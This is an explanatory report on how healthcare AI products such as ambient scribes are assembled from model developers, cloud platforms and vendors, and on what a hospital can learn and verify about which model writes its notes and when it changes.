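# Which AI model a healthcare product is built on, and what a buyer can verify

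## How a healthcare AI product is put together

Hospitals and clinics buy software that drafts visit notes, summarises patients' charts, proposes billing codes and answers routine messages. Most of the newer products contain a large AI model, which the seller often pays another company to use, usually over the internet. So a hospital that wants to know which model handles its patients' information, and how good that model is, has to ask about a product that several companies helped build, though it has probably dealt with only one or two of them.

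### The parties

A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose AI model that other companies build products on. In software that drafts notes, the foundation model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The *model developer* is the company that trained the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's *weights*. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

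Many software companies would rather not do that themselves, so they use a *cloud model platform*, a service that hosts models from one or more developers and rents access to them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) gives Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure as commercial examples. It also describes a shorter route, in which a company gets access directly from the developer. On both routes, the company's software reaches the model through a programming interface (an API). The software sends the platform or developer a request containing instructions, the text to work on and usually the name of the model wanted, and it receives the model's output in reply.

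The *application vendor* is the company that builds and sells the healthcare product. The *deployer* is the hospital, clinic or health system that puts the product into use, also called "the buyer" when the topic is purchasing. The *electronic health record*, or record system, is the database and screens that clinicians use to read and write nearly everything about a patient's care. Epic, the dominant American supplier of record systems, has 42% of the hospital market, according to Fierce Healthcare's article *Epic's AI scribe goes live*, so its AI decisions affect many hospitals at once.

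Researchers call this kind of arrangement an AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as *upstream* of another if it provides inputs that the other's AI work depends on, and the recipient as *downstream*. A model developer is therefore upstream of an application vendor, and the vendor is upstream of the hospital. The paper maps about 9,700 organisations using more than 13,000 public documents, and warns that the map is incomplete because public documents omit private deals. A contract between a medical software vendor and a cloud company can easily be one of those deals.

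One company can fill several of these roles. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) gives examples from the market for note-drafting tools. Microsoft sells cloud computing through Azure and also sells its own note-drafting product, DAX. Amazon's clinic chain, One Medical, uses Amazon's note-drafting product on Amazon's model platform, so a single corporate group is the cloud model platform, the application vendor and the deployer.

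Epic is another mixed case. It supplies the record system, and it also became an application vendor in February 2026, when it released its own note-drafting feature, AI Charting. When the feature came out, Fierce Healthcare quoted an Epic spokesperson as saying that the company uses "a variety of different models through the Microsoft Azure platform". The quote does not identify the models.

Abridge, one of the largest vendors of note-drafting tools, has been more specific in places. On its website, it credits OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a 25% relative gain on part of its own quality evaluation. But Healthcare Brew reports that Abridge plans to train a model on top of Nemotron, a family of models whose weights Nvidia publishes, and to keep using a mix of its own models and those of labs like OpenAI and Anthropic. So a hospital can't tell from the GPT-5.5 announcement which model wrote a particular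 note.

Splitting the work up like this mostly lowers everyone's costs, since each company can specialise. But *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out that it also blurs who is responsible for what, which makes it harder to enforce quality controls or assign liability.

### One visit, from microphone to signed note

An *ambient scribe*, for example, records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the clinician's note from it. The Peterson institute calls scribes the first large-scale use of generative AI in health systems, and in March 2025 it counted about 60 companies selling them in the United States.

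A fictional hospital, Alder Valley, has bought a scribe from an application vendor. The scribe appears inside the hospital's record system, which a different company supplies. To write the notes, the scribe calls a model developer's language model, which runs on a cloud company's platform. The product therefore involves four businesses besides the hospital.

This set-up is ordinary. Clinicians at the health system Onvida use Ambience's scribe without leaving Epic's software, and they start the recording in Haiku, Epic's mobile app, according to HIT Consultant (2025). Epic also keeps a list of outside scribes that follow its recommended practices for integration. The list includes Ambience, Suki and Commure, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic adds Ambience Healthcare's AI to its Toolbox program*.

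The Peterson institute breaks a scribe's work into three operations: speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript, a language model turns the transcript into a note, and an integration with the record system files the note. With Alder Valley's companies filled in, a visit goes like this:

1. The patient agrees to the recording, and the clinician starts it in the record system's mobile app. The hospital is acting here, with the record-system company's software.
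2. The app passes the audio to the application vendor. The vendor runs a speech recognition model, which produces a transcript.
3. The vendor's software assembles a request. It combines the transcript with instructions that the vendor's staff wrote (which headings a cardiology note should have, say), adds the name of a model, and sends the whole thing to the cloud model platform.
4. The cloud company runs the model on its own machines and returns the text of a note. The model developer does nothing at this point. It trained the model months ago and supplied it to the cloud company.
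5. The vendor's software fits the text into Alder Valley's template and files it in the record system as a draft.
6. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. It is now the clinician's note.

Steps 2 and 4 use different models, and both can introduce errors. If a note names the wrong drug, the speech recogniser may have misheard the name, or the language model may have written something nobody said. The clinician sees the same wrong word in either case, so a hospital investigating a bad note would have to consider both models. From here on, "the model" means the language model in step 4, since that is the part a vendor is most likely to rent from someone else.

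Safety depends heavily on step 6, the clinician's review. The health system leaders who advised the Peterson institute knew that drafts can leave things out or get them wrong. They broadly agreed that they could reduce or accept the risk, partly because clinicians review the notes. Clinicians check the draft against their memory of the visit, but this doesn't verify which model produced it, and they have no particular reason to wonder.

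Vendors increasingly use the same recording to propose billing codes, laboratory orders and referrals as well, and each of these features can involve its own requests. Alder Valley's scribe only writes notes, which keeps the example simple.

The requests in step 3 go through the vendor's cloud account, under the vendor's contract. Alder Valley may well be a customer of the same cloud company, since most health systems already rent storage and computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but the hospital's own account has no record of these requests.

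### Who signs with whom

A recorded visit contains patient data, which in the United States is subject to the privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rules generally require a hospital to have a written contract, called a *business associate agreement* (BAA), with any outside company (a "business associate") that handles patient data on its behalf.

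The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rules, lists ten requirements for the agreement. These include specifying what the company may do with the data and prohibiting any other use. The company must also protect the data, report breaches, help the hospital answer patients who ask for copies or corrections, open its records to HHS, and return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible. The hospital must be able to end the contract over a serious violation. All ten requirements concern patient data rather than the software that processes it, so a hospital and a vendor can sign a complete and lawful agreement that doesn't mention an AI model.

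At Alder Valley, the hospital signs a BAA with the application vendor. The vendor signs one with the cloud company, because the cloud company receives the transcript in step 3. The hospital and the cloud company have no agreement with each other about the scribe. The hospital also has an agreement with the record-system company, which it needed long before it bought a scribe.

This is deliberate. In the rule that extended the privacy duties to subcontractors, HHS (2013) gave an example with the same structure, in which a hospital or other healthcare organisation hires a contractor, who delegates some of the work to a subcontractor, who delegates to another. Every company that handles patient data is a business associate, and each must get written assurances from the one it hires, however far "down the chain" the data travels. Some commenters on the draft rule worried that hospitals would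 start seeking direct contracts with subcontractors. HHS answered that the rule does not require this, and that it did not expect hospitals to be confused on the point.

This is a sensible way to protect data. A hospital could not realistically negotiate with every company its vendors hire, and it doesn't need to, because each of those companies is directly liable under the rules. Under HHS's guidance on cloud computing, a cloud company that stores patient data for a vendor is likewise a business associate, even if the data is encrypted and the cloud company has no key.

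The vendor must hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions it accepted, but nothing in the list of ten requires it to tell the hospital who they are. HHS says the parties may adapt its sample wording, so a hospital is free to ask for more. Whether any other law requires the vendor to disclose its model is a separate question.

Whether the model developer is a business associate depends on the route. At Alder Valley, the cloud company runs the model and the developer never receives patient data, so the developer is not a business associate and signs no BAA for the scribe. Although its model writes the note, the developer doesn't appear anywhere in the paperwork.

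If the vendor sent its requests directly to the developer, the developer would sign with the vendor in the cloud company's place. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* is a contract of this type between OpenAI and its "Customer", and signing it commits both to a BAA. The Customer is responsible for getting the model's output back to the right "Upstream Customer", which evidently means the customer's own customer, such as a hospital. (Cen and colleagues use "upstream" for the opposite direction.) The hospital appears in the contract only as somebody the vendor has to deal with.

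### How common these products are

In August 2026 UPMC, a large health system based in Pittsburgh, published a survey of health system leaders by its Center for Connected Medicine and KLAS Research, a health technology research firm. According to UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), more than 90% of the organisations had deployed AI from outside companies. Clinical documentation was the most common use, at 52%, ahead of billing and coding at 36%. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, puts the share using outside AI at 93% and says the documentation category includes ambient scribes.

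The sample was very small. It comprised executives and leaders in IT and clinical informatics from 27 health systems, according to Pennic, so 93% is 25 respondents. At least one question had fewer answers. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 11 of 25 respondents had a data platform or other environment where they could test outside AI. The percentages for documentation and billing also fit a base of 25 but not 27, so the 52% is most likely 13 respondents. A sample this size can establish that buying AI from outside is normal among such organisations, but it is too small to distinguish 52% from 40% or 65%.

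UPMC also has an interest in the subject, since the announcement of the survey promotes Ahavi, its own platform for testing other companies' AI. That gives UPMC a reason to stress how few health systems have somewhere to run such tests, but a less obvious reason to inflate the share that buys AI. A bigger problem is that "third-party AI" includes products such as tools for reading medical images, many of which contain no foundation model. The documentation figure is therefore a better guide to how many hospitals are in Alder Valley's position.

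Some of the leaders said that AI inside a vendor's platform can be hard to validate. Alder Valley's scribe is this kind of AI. Its clinicians see a record button and a draft, and its lawyers have an agreement about patient data. In step 3, the vendor sends the model's name to the cloud company several times an hour for every clinician who uses the tool, but the hospital may not learn the name at any of these steps.

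## What it means to say which model a product runs on

Suppose Alder Valley asks its scribe vendor which model writes the notes, and the vendor answers "Claude". The answer may be honest, but it doesn't identify the model, because Claude is the name of Anthropic's whole range. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 16 Claude models as active. The most expensive cost about ten times as much to run as the cheapest. Even with an exact model name, Alder Valley wouldn't know how the vendor has set the model up or what else the vendor's software does to the text.

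A complete answer has seven levels. Four identify the model itself: the developer, the model family, the size or price tier, and the snapshot. The other three cover what happens to the model afterwards, namely any further training by the vendor, the serving configuration, and the system around the model. Two products can match at one level and differ at the next. A comparison of Alder Valley's scribe with a rival vendor's scribe at Birch Lane, also a fictional clinic, illustrates this.

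### From developer to snapshot

Both vendors might truthfully say that they use a model from Google, which identifies the *developer*. The scribes can still differ in *model family*, a line of models that a developer offers under one name. Google has Gemini, which customers normally reach over the internet, and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. If Alder Valley's scribe uses Gemini through Google's cloud and Birch Lane's vendor runs Gemma on its own machines, Google's computers process Alder Valley's transcripts but never receive Birch Lane's.

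Suppose both vendors use Claude instead. Within a family, developers offer several *tiers*, which trade capability against price and speed. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that is on average slightly shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, published when the model came out in September 2026, listed these prices per million tokens of input and output: $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1, $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5, and $1 and $5 for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 also had an earlier knowledge cutoff than the other three (February 2025 rather than June 2026), so a scribe built on it might not recognise a drug that reached the market between those dates.

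If both scribes use Sonnet, they can still use different *snapshots*. A snapshot is a version of the model whose weights do not change. Each request from the vendor's software specifies a snapshot with a short string called a model ID. In `claude-sonnet-5-5`, for example, the parts stand for the family, the tier and version 5.5. Birch Lane's vendor may have left its software on `claude-sonnet-4-6`, an older version that Anthropic still supported in November.

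Some model names are *aliases*, which the developer or cloud platform can point to a newer snapshot (a fixed version of the model) without changing the name. Nobody can reliably tell an alias from a snapshot by its name alone. At OpenAI, `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` is a snapshot and `gpt-4.1` is an alias, according to Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026), a guide for people who run websites that quotes the developers' documentation. But a snapshot's name doesn't always include a date, because Anthropic dropped dates from its IDs with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the model behind an ID "remains constant for the lifetime of that ID", except for the aliases of some earlier models. So `claude-sonnet-5-5` is a snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias.

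When Digital Matters checked OpenAI's pages in October 2026, it found a single undated ID for each GPT-6 model and no statement of whether the model behind that ID could change. A hospital that gets a model ID from its vendor may therefore still not know whether the ID refers to one fixed model.

### What the vendor does with the model

A vendor can continue training a snapshot, for example on several thousand visit notes that clinicians have corrected. This *further training* changes the weights, so the result is strictly a new model, though it starts with everything the base model learned. If both vendors start from the same snapshot and only Birch Lane's vendor trains it further, the two scribes share a base model but run different weights.

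A model's *serving configuration* is the settings it runs under, which include numerical precision, the limit on output length, and reasoning effort. Lower precision means storing the weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate. A tight output limit could cut off the end of a long note. Reasoning effort controls how much working the model does before it answers. Anthropic's default effort was "high" for Sonnet 5.5 and "medium" for Opus 5.5, so a vendor that relied on the default and moved from Sonnet to Opus would change the effort setting as well as the model tier.

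The available settings can change while the snapshot stays the same. Anthropic offers a faster and more expensive mode for some models. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic gave a month's notice on October 30, 2026 that it would remove this mode from Opus 4.8, after which requests for it would produce an error. Opus 4.8 itself isn't due to retire before May 2027.

The last level is the *surrounding system*: the vendor's instructions, any documents its software retrieves and adds to the request, filters on what goes in or comes out, and a router if there is one. Suppose both scribes match at every other level, and a patient with chest pain says he isn't short of breath. Alder Valley's vendor tells the model to record symptoms the patient denies, while Birch Lane's tells it to keep notes short. Alder Valley's note includes "denies shortness of breath" and Birch Lane's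 omits it. A cardiologist might reasonably conclude that Birch Lane has a worse model, even though both scribes use the same one.

### Identity and capability level

None of the seven levels measures quality. *Capability level* means how well a model, as configured, performs the tasks at hand. A hospital can know exactly which model a product runs on without knowing the model's capability level, and can test the product thoroughly without learning which model it runs on.

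A single snapshot can have several capability levels. Claude Opus 5 has five reasoning levels, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Developers offer this setting because more reasoning tends to help with hard tasks but costs more and takes longer. If a patient says she stopped her blood pressure tablets in March, then ten minutes later mentions taking one that morning, the model might catch the contradiction at a high reasoning level and flag it for the clinician. At a low level, it might just list the drug as current. For a simple ear infection visit, the two levels might well produce equally good notes.

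Different models can also perform similarly. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (June 2026) that the model performed close to Opus 4.8 at lower prices. The similarity depended on the task, however, and Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 was much weaker than its current Opus models at cybersecurity.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, gives a similar example. On a widely used test of fixing software bugs, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.9%. Cursor's researchers argue that the test understates real differences between the models that show up on a broader range of tasks.

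A model's tier isn't a reliable guide to its quality either. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 is cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, even though Fable is the premium tier. These comparisons mostly cover programming and office work, so they are weak evidence of which model would write the better visit note.

### Two names for one model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 together in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Each has its own model ID, so an inventory based on IDs would count two models. By the definitions above, they have the same underlying weights but different filters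 in the surrounding system. The difference would rarely matter for an ordinary scribe, but it might for a hospital's infectious disease researchers.

Safeguards can also change which model answers. An exact ID fixes which model the name stands for, but it doesn't guarantee that this model answers every request. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it had Opus 4.8 answer queries on some topics instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts this at under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledges that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. The topics included certain requests about biology and chemistry, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). So if Alder Valley's scribe had run on Fable 5, Opus 4.8 could conceivably have written the note for a visit about a laboratory infection or a pesticide poisoning,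 even though the vendor had requested Fable by its exact ID.

### An alias that moves overnight

Suppose instead that the vendor's software requests a model by its alias, and the developer switches that alias to a different snapshot overnight. The next morning, a different model writes Alder Valley's notes. The vendor hasn't changed its software, and its staff may not have noticed. If they told the hospital last year which family, tier and snapshot they use, the family and tier are probably still correct, but the snapshot is now wrong.

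An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a newer version. Digital Matters reports that OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to the newest fast model in ChatGPT, and that OpenAI warns it will update the snapshot regularly. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before a breaking change behind one of its aliases, but the email goes to Google's customer, which here is the vendor rather than the buyer. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release. It recommended aliases for experiments and specific versions for everything else.

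An alias can stand for two models at once. According to Anthropic's documentation, the alias `opus` in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, points to Opus 5.5 on Google's cloud platform and to Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's. Two scribe vendors using such an alias could give a hospital the same model name on the same day and be running different models. To identify the model from an alias in a log, a reader also needs to know the date, the platform and which model the alias pointed to.

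### A router that sends nine notes in ten to a smaller model

A *router* is software that sends each request to one of several models, often by cost or difficulty. Suppose Alder Valley's vendor advertises Opus 5.5, but its router sends nine in ten notes to Haiku 4.5. At the September prices, Haiku cost a quarter as much per token as Opus, so if the notes are equally long, routing cuts the vendor's model bill by about two-thirds. That saving gives the vendor an obvious incentive, but routing may also be a good design if the smaller model handles routine visits well.

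No single model name describes this product correctly, because it runs on more than one model and Opus 5.5 writes a tenth of the notes. The hospital has to ask what share of the notes each model writes and which model wrote any particular note.

Routing also complicates testing. A hospital that reviews 20 notes at random has about a 12% chance of seeing none from Opus. And if the router reserves Opus for difficult visits, Opus's notes may contain more errors than Haiku's only because the visits were harder. The hospital could easily mistake this effect of routing for a difference between the models.

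### A vendor's "own" model

Some vendors say that they use their own clinical model, which can leave out that it was built from another company's model. This happened outside healthcare in March 2026, when Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for writing software, and presented it as a new Cursor model. Cursor had built it from Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes. The launch materials did not mention Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger later called the omission "a miss". Moonshot backed Cursor's account and said that the arrangement was an authorised commercial partnership through another company, Fireworks AI, so the problem was disclosure rather than permission.

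Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report*, published the same month, is much more open. Cursor's researchers chose Kimi K2.5 as the base model after running internal tests and considering how well it would perform in service. They first continued its original kind of training on a large body of mostly computer code. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks and was rewarded for good solutions.

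Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi but did much of the work itself. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports an estimate by Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, that only about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base. On Cursor's internal programming test, Composer 2 scored 61.3, against 44.2 for its predecessor and 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody can work out from the base's share of the training how much of Composer 2's behaviour comes from Kimi, or which of Kimi's behaviours or weaknesses remain.

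The base model's name isn't enough either. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2 and the improved Composer 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5. To identify such a model, a buyer needs both the base model's snapshot and the vendor's version number.

The same will apply to scribes if Abridge goes ahead with its plan to train a model on top of Nvidia's Nemotron. A vendor that does this can truthfully call the result its own model. The hospital would have to get the version history from the vendor, since the base model's developer has no part in the later training and may not know about it.

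### What medical researchers record

These distinctions also matter in medical research, because other people can't interpret or repeat a study without knowing what it tested. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) lists the minimum that a report on a clinical language model should contain. For the model, the report should give its name and version, the date of access, the prompts, the sources from which the system retrieves documents, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Beyond the model's name, much of this information describes the serving configuration and the surrounding system.

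Patil and colleagues consider it straightforward to identify the exact model when its weights are published or its version is fixed. It is harder for commercial products that change continuously, whose vendors may not disclose the exact weights or even a detailed version identifier. For these products, they recommend recording the vendor's version name, the exact dates of use, and any changes the vendor announced during the study. Researchers should keep the inputs and outputs where possible, so that others can still interpret the findings after the model is no longer available. If the vendor doesn't guarantee a stable version, researchers should report that as a limitation.

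This checklist is careful, but part of it is out of date. Sonnet 5.5 rejects any request that sets a non-default temperature, so a study of it has no temperature choice to report. Reasoning effort is now the more informative setting, and the checklist doesn't mention it by name.

The article by Patil and colleagues is a viewpoint, so it shows what some specialists recommend rather than what studies usually do. *Artificial intelligence in orthodontics* (Chandio, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on 48 publications, gives a hint about practice. For studies of generative AI, the reviewers recorded the model's identity, version and time of evaluation "where reported". This suggests that some studies omitted these details, though the reviewers may just have been cautious.

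Patil and colleagues similarly want hospitals to record the model version, inputs and outputs in audit logs for tools connected to the record system, and to validate a tool again after a change to the model, the prompts or the retrieved documents.

### Which level each purpose needs

How much of this a hospital needs to know depends on why it is asking. A privacy officer mainly wants to know which companies receive the data, and that doesn't depend on whether the model is version 5 or 5.5. But where the model processes requests can matter. In 2025, Anthropic noted that Amazon's and Google's platforms offered newer Claude models through either a global connection, which could process a request wherever there was capacity, or a regional one, which kept the data within a particular area. A hospital that has promised to keep data in the country would need to know which one its vendor uses.

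Planning for continuity requires knowing the snapshot, because developers retire models one version at a time. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and gave exactly 60 for Opus 4.5, announcing on November 23, 2026, that it would retire the model on January 22, 2027. After that date, requests for the model on Anthropic's own platform will fail. OpenAI promises six months' notice for its generally available models, according to Digital Matters. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude have their own retirement schedules, so the date can vary by platform. The notice goes to the developer's or platform's customer, so unless the vendor passes it on promptly, Alder Valley could have much less than 60 days to test the replacement.

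| Purpose | What the hospital has to establish | Level it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy review | Which companies receive patient data, and where they process it | The company that runs each model, including every model a router can choose, and the processing region. The developer matters if it receives the data. Tier and snapshot rarely do. |
| Clinical validation | Whether test results apply to the product that clinicians will use | The snapshot, any further training, the serving configuration and the whole surrounding system, including the router's rules |
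| Incident investigation | What produced one particular note | The same detail as for validation, but for a single request: the model that actually answered, and the settings and instructions in force at that moment. An alias is enough only if someone can establish where it pointed. |
| Continuity of supply | When the model will become unavailable, and who will hear first | The snapshot and the cloud platform, which together determine the retirement date. For a vendor's own model, the base model and the company that hosts it. |

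## Whether a hospital needs to know the model

Hospitals run plenty of equipment without knowing who made the parts inside it, and Alder Valley could reasonably treat its scribe the same way. The argument that it should ask about the model goes like this:

1. Models differ in ways that matter to care.
2. Evidence gathered on one model does not carry over to its replacement.
3. A hospital's own tests of the product will not catch every such difference.
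4. So the hospital needs to know which model the product runs on, and to hear when it changes.

This is a strong reason for hospitals to be told about changes. Knowing the model's name is less useful for predicting how good the notes will be than for coping with a model's withdrawal or investigating a harmful note.

### How often models guess

Language models sometimes give a confident wrong answer instead of declining to answer, and some do it far more than others. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with difficult factual questions in six fields, including health, and allows models to decline. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm calculates the share that received a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls this share the hallucination rate, but it measures how often a model guesses. According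 to Artificial Analysis (2025), models guess because most tests don't penalise wrong answers, which gives developers an incentive to build models that attempt every question.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess on questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

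Astra and Opus ran at "max" effort, while the two Gemini models ran at "high", their top setting. Effort alone can change the rate a lot. Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high, so a hospital that knew only the name "Gemini 4 Carbon" wouldn't know which figure applied to its product.

The rate is also easy to misread because it's a share of the questions a model didn't get right, not of all its answers. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on 11% of the rest, or about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Opus 5.5's scores work out to about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones. So Opus gave more right answers than Carbon, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. A clinician who looks up every claim might prefer Opus, while one who is skimming between appointments would be safer with Carbon. A model can also have a low rate without being capable. LFM3-1.7B,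 a very small model that presumably declines most of the questions, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

The benchmark tests a model's recall, so its rates are more relevant to products that answer patients' questions from the model's own knowledge than to scribes, which work from a transcript. The nearest equivalent for a scribe might be a patient who says she takes "a little white pill for my heart". One model might write that down, and another might supply the name of a drug. It's plausible that a model that guesses on the benchmark would also guess here, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

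### The same clinical task on different models

Studies of clinical work come closer to what a hospital is buying, though they tend to be small. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (July 2026), Verma, Bains and colleagues had models write daily progress notes from transcripts of simulated ward rounds. They ran one case through five Claude and Llama models while they improved the prompt. They then gave the best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its direct upgrade, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same five cases and the same final prompt.

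Two physicians broke each case into the separate facts a note should contain. Three physicians then marked each fact as correct, partly wrong, missing or unsupported by the transcript. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 69% right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 80%. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time.

Most of the errors were omissions. Across the two models, about 15.5% of the facts were missing and 7.2% were partly wrong, while 2.6% of the items were unsupported additions. Omissions are a problem for a product whose main safeguard is the clinician's review, because they are harder to notice than a wrong statement on the screen.

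The physicians rated most of the errors as likely to cause little or no harm, though, and the difference between the two models' severity scores was small enough to be due to chance. So the study is reasonable evidence that the choice of model affects how complete a note is, but it doesn't establish that one model's notes were safer.

*Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* (Gökçay Canpolat, Baş Aksu and colleagues, 2026) compared models from three developers on a harder task. Secondary hypertension is high blood pressure with an identifiable cause, such as a hormone-producing tumour. The researchers wrote ten cases and asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis, a plan for tests and treatment, follow-up, and advice for the patient. Three senior clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 7 without knowing which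 model wrote each one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first in nine of the ten cases. The median scores were 6.0 for GPT-5.2 and 5.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. The models differed most in cases that needed complex reasoning and least in whether they proposed an efficient set of tests.

These results are less certain than "nine out of ten" sounds. Each model answered each case only once, so the study's 90 ratings cover 30 answers, and a second run could have produced different results. The researchers acknowledge that the clinicians may also have recognised a model's style. They call their findings hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

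The two studies support a modest version of the first premise. Models available at about the same time, even two from the same family, can produce noticeably different clinical text. But intensive care rounds and rare causes of hypertension are difficult subjects, and the difference may well be much smaller for a sore throat.

### When the model changes

The intensive care study also works as a before-and-after test of a model upgrade. Accuracy rose by 11 points with the same cases, prompt and physicians. If anything, the set-up favoured the older model, because the researchers had refined the prompt before the newer model was available to them. A hospital that had tested a scribe built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have had an outdated accuracy figure after the upgrade. The mistake would have been harmless in this case because the product had improved.

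Other upgrades are more mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' overall index, but its guessing rate was 59%, up from 50%. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, also improved on the overall index, but it scored 14 points lower than the previous version on a test of questions about software because it left out key facts more often.

An earlier change had the opposite result. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its guessing rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than Sol on a set of work tasks from 44 occupations. Elo rates models by head-to-head comparison, and on the usual version of the scale, a gap of that size means judges would prefer Astra's work about 44% of the time. Astra also took about half as many steps per task, which may partly explain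 its lower score.

A model that is better overall but omits more would be a bad upgrade for a scribe. The vendor could honestly call it an improvement, and clinicians might take weeks to notice that more was missing from the notes.

Upgrades are also frequent. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). On a test of reasoning over long professional documents, Neon scored 33.4% at high effort but unexpectedly dropped to 28.0% at the higher "xhigh" setting. Carbon, the model it improved on, had scored 28.4% at high effort, so a vendor that moved from Carbon at high to Neon at xhigh would have gained nothing on this kind of task.

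A vendor doesn't have to switch every time a developer releases a new model, since older snapshots usually stay available for months. But price can be a reason to switch. Neon costs 25% less per token than Carbon at standard prices, which is a significant saving for a vendor that processes thousands of visits a day.

### What a hospital's own tests miss

Alder Valley wouldn't need to be told about the model if it could detect every important difference by testing the scribe. But serious errors are rare, and detecting them takes very large samples.

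Suppose the scribe writes the wrong drug name in 1 note out of 200, and in 1 out of 100 after a model change. If Alder Valley's clinicians produce 1,000 notes a day, they now have ten such errors to catch each day instead of five. A reviewer who checks 50 of the new notes has about a 60% chance of finding no wrong drug names. To distinguish the two error rates reliably by the usual statistical standards, the hospital would need to check about 4,700 notes from each model. At ten minutes a note, that is nearly 800 hours per model.

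Reviewers also disagree with each other. In the intensive care study, the three physicians' first-round markings had an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians later resolved their differences, but a hospital with a single reviewer has no second set of markings to compare.

Tests also miss some failures because people mostly test for the ones they expect. A hospital that checks drug names, doses and allergies may not think to check whether the notes still record what the patient denied.

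Local testing is still useful because a moderate sample will reveal a large drop in quality, which is what a hospital should worry about most. But an ordinary test will usually miss small changes in rare errors, which can add up to a lot of harm across a year of visits.

### What the hospital could do with the information

If a hospital's tests miss a rare error, knowing the model's name won't reveal it. The name helps only if it leads to something the hospital can use.

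The most obvious reason to tell a hospital about a model change is so that it knows when to test the product. A hospital can't test every week, but it can test after a change if it is told about it, even without the model's name. The American Medical Association (AMA) has adopted a similar principle for the AI tools that insurers use in reviewing care. In June 2026 it said it would push for regular audits, including audits triggered by significant changes to the model, which someone would have to report.

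Knowing the model's name lets a hospital use evidence gathered by others. If Alder Valley knows which model it uses, and another hospital finds that this model tends to drop negative findings from notes, Alder Valley can check its own notes for the same problem. Thousands of notes are too many for one hospital to check, but hospitals using the same model could share the work.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

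The model's name matters more when the model becomes unavailable. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A developer's normal retirement notice would not have helped, because the government ordered the withdrawal.

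Many scribes probably didn't depend on these models, which were presumably among the most expensive available. But it's worth considering what would have happened to a hospital whose scribe did.

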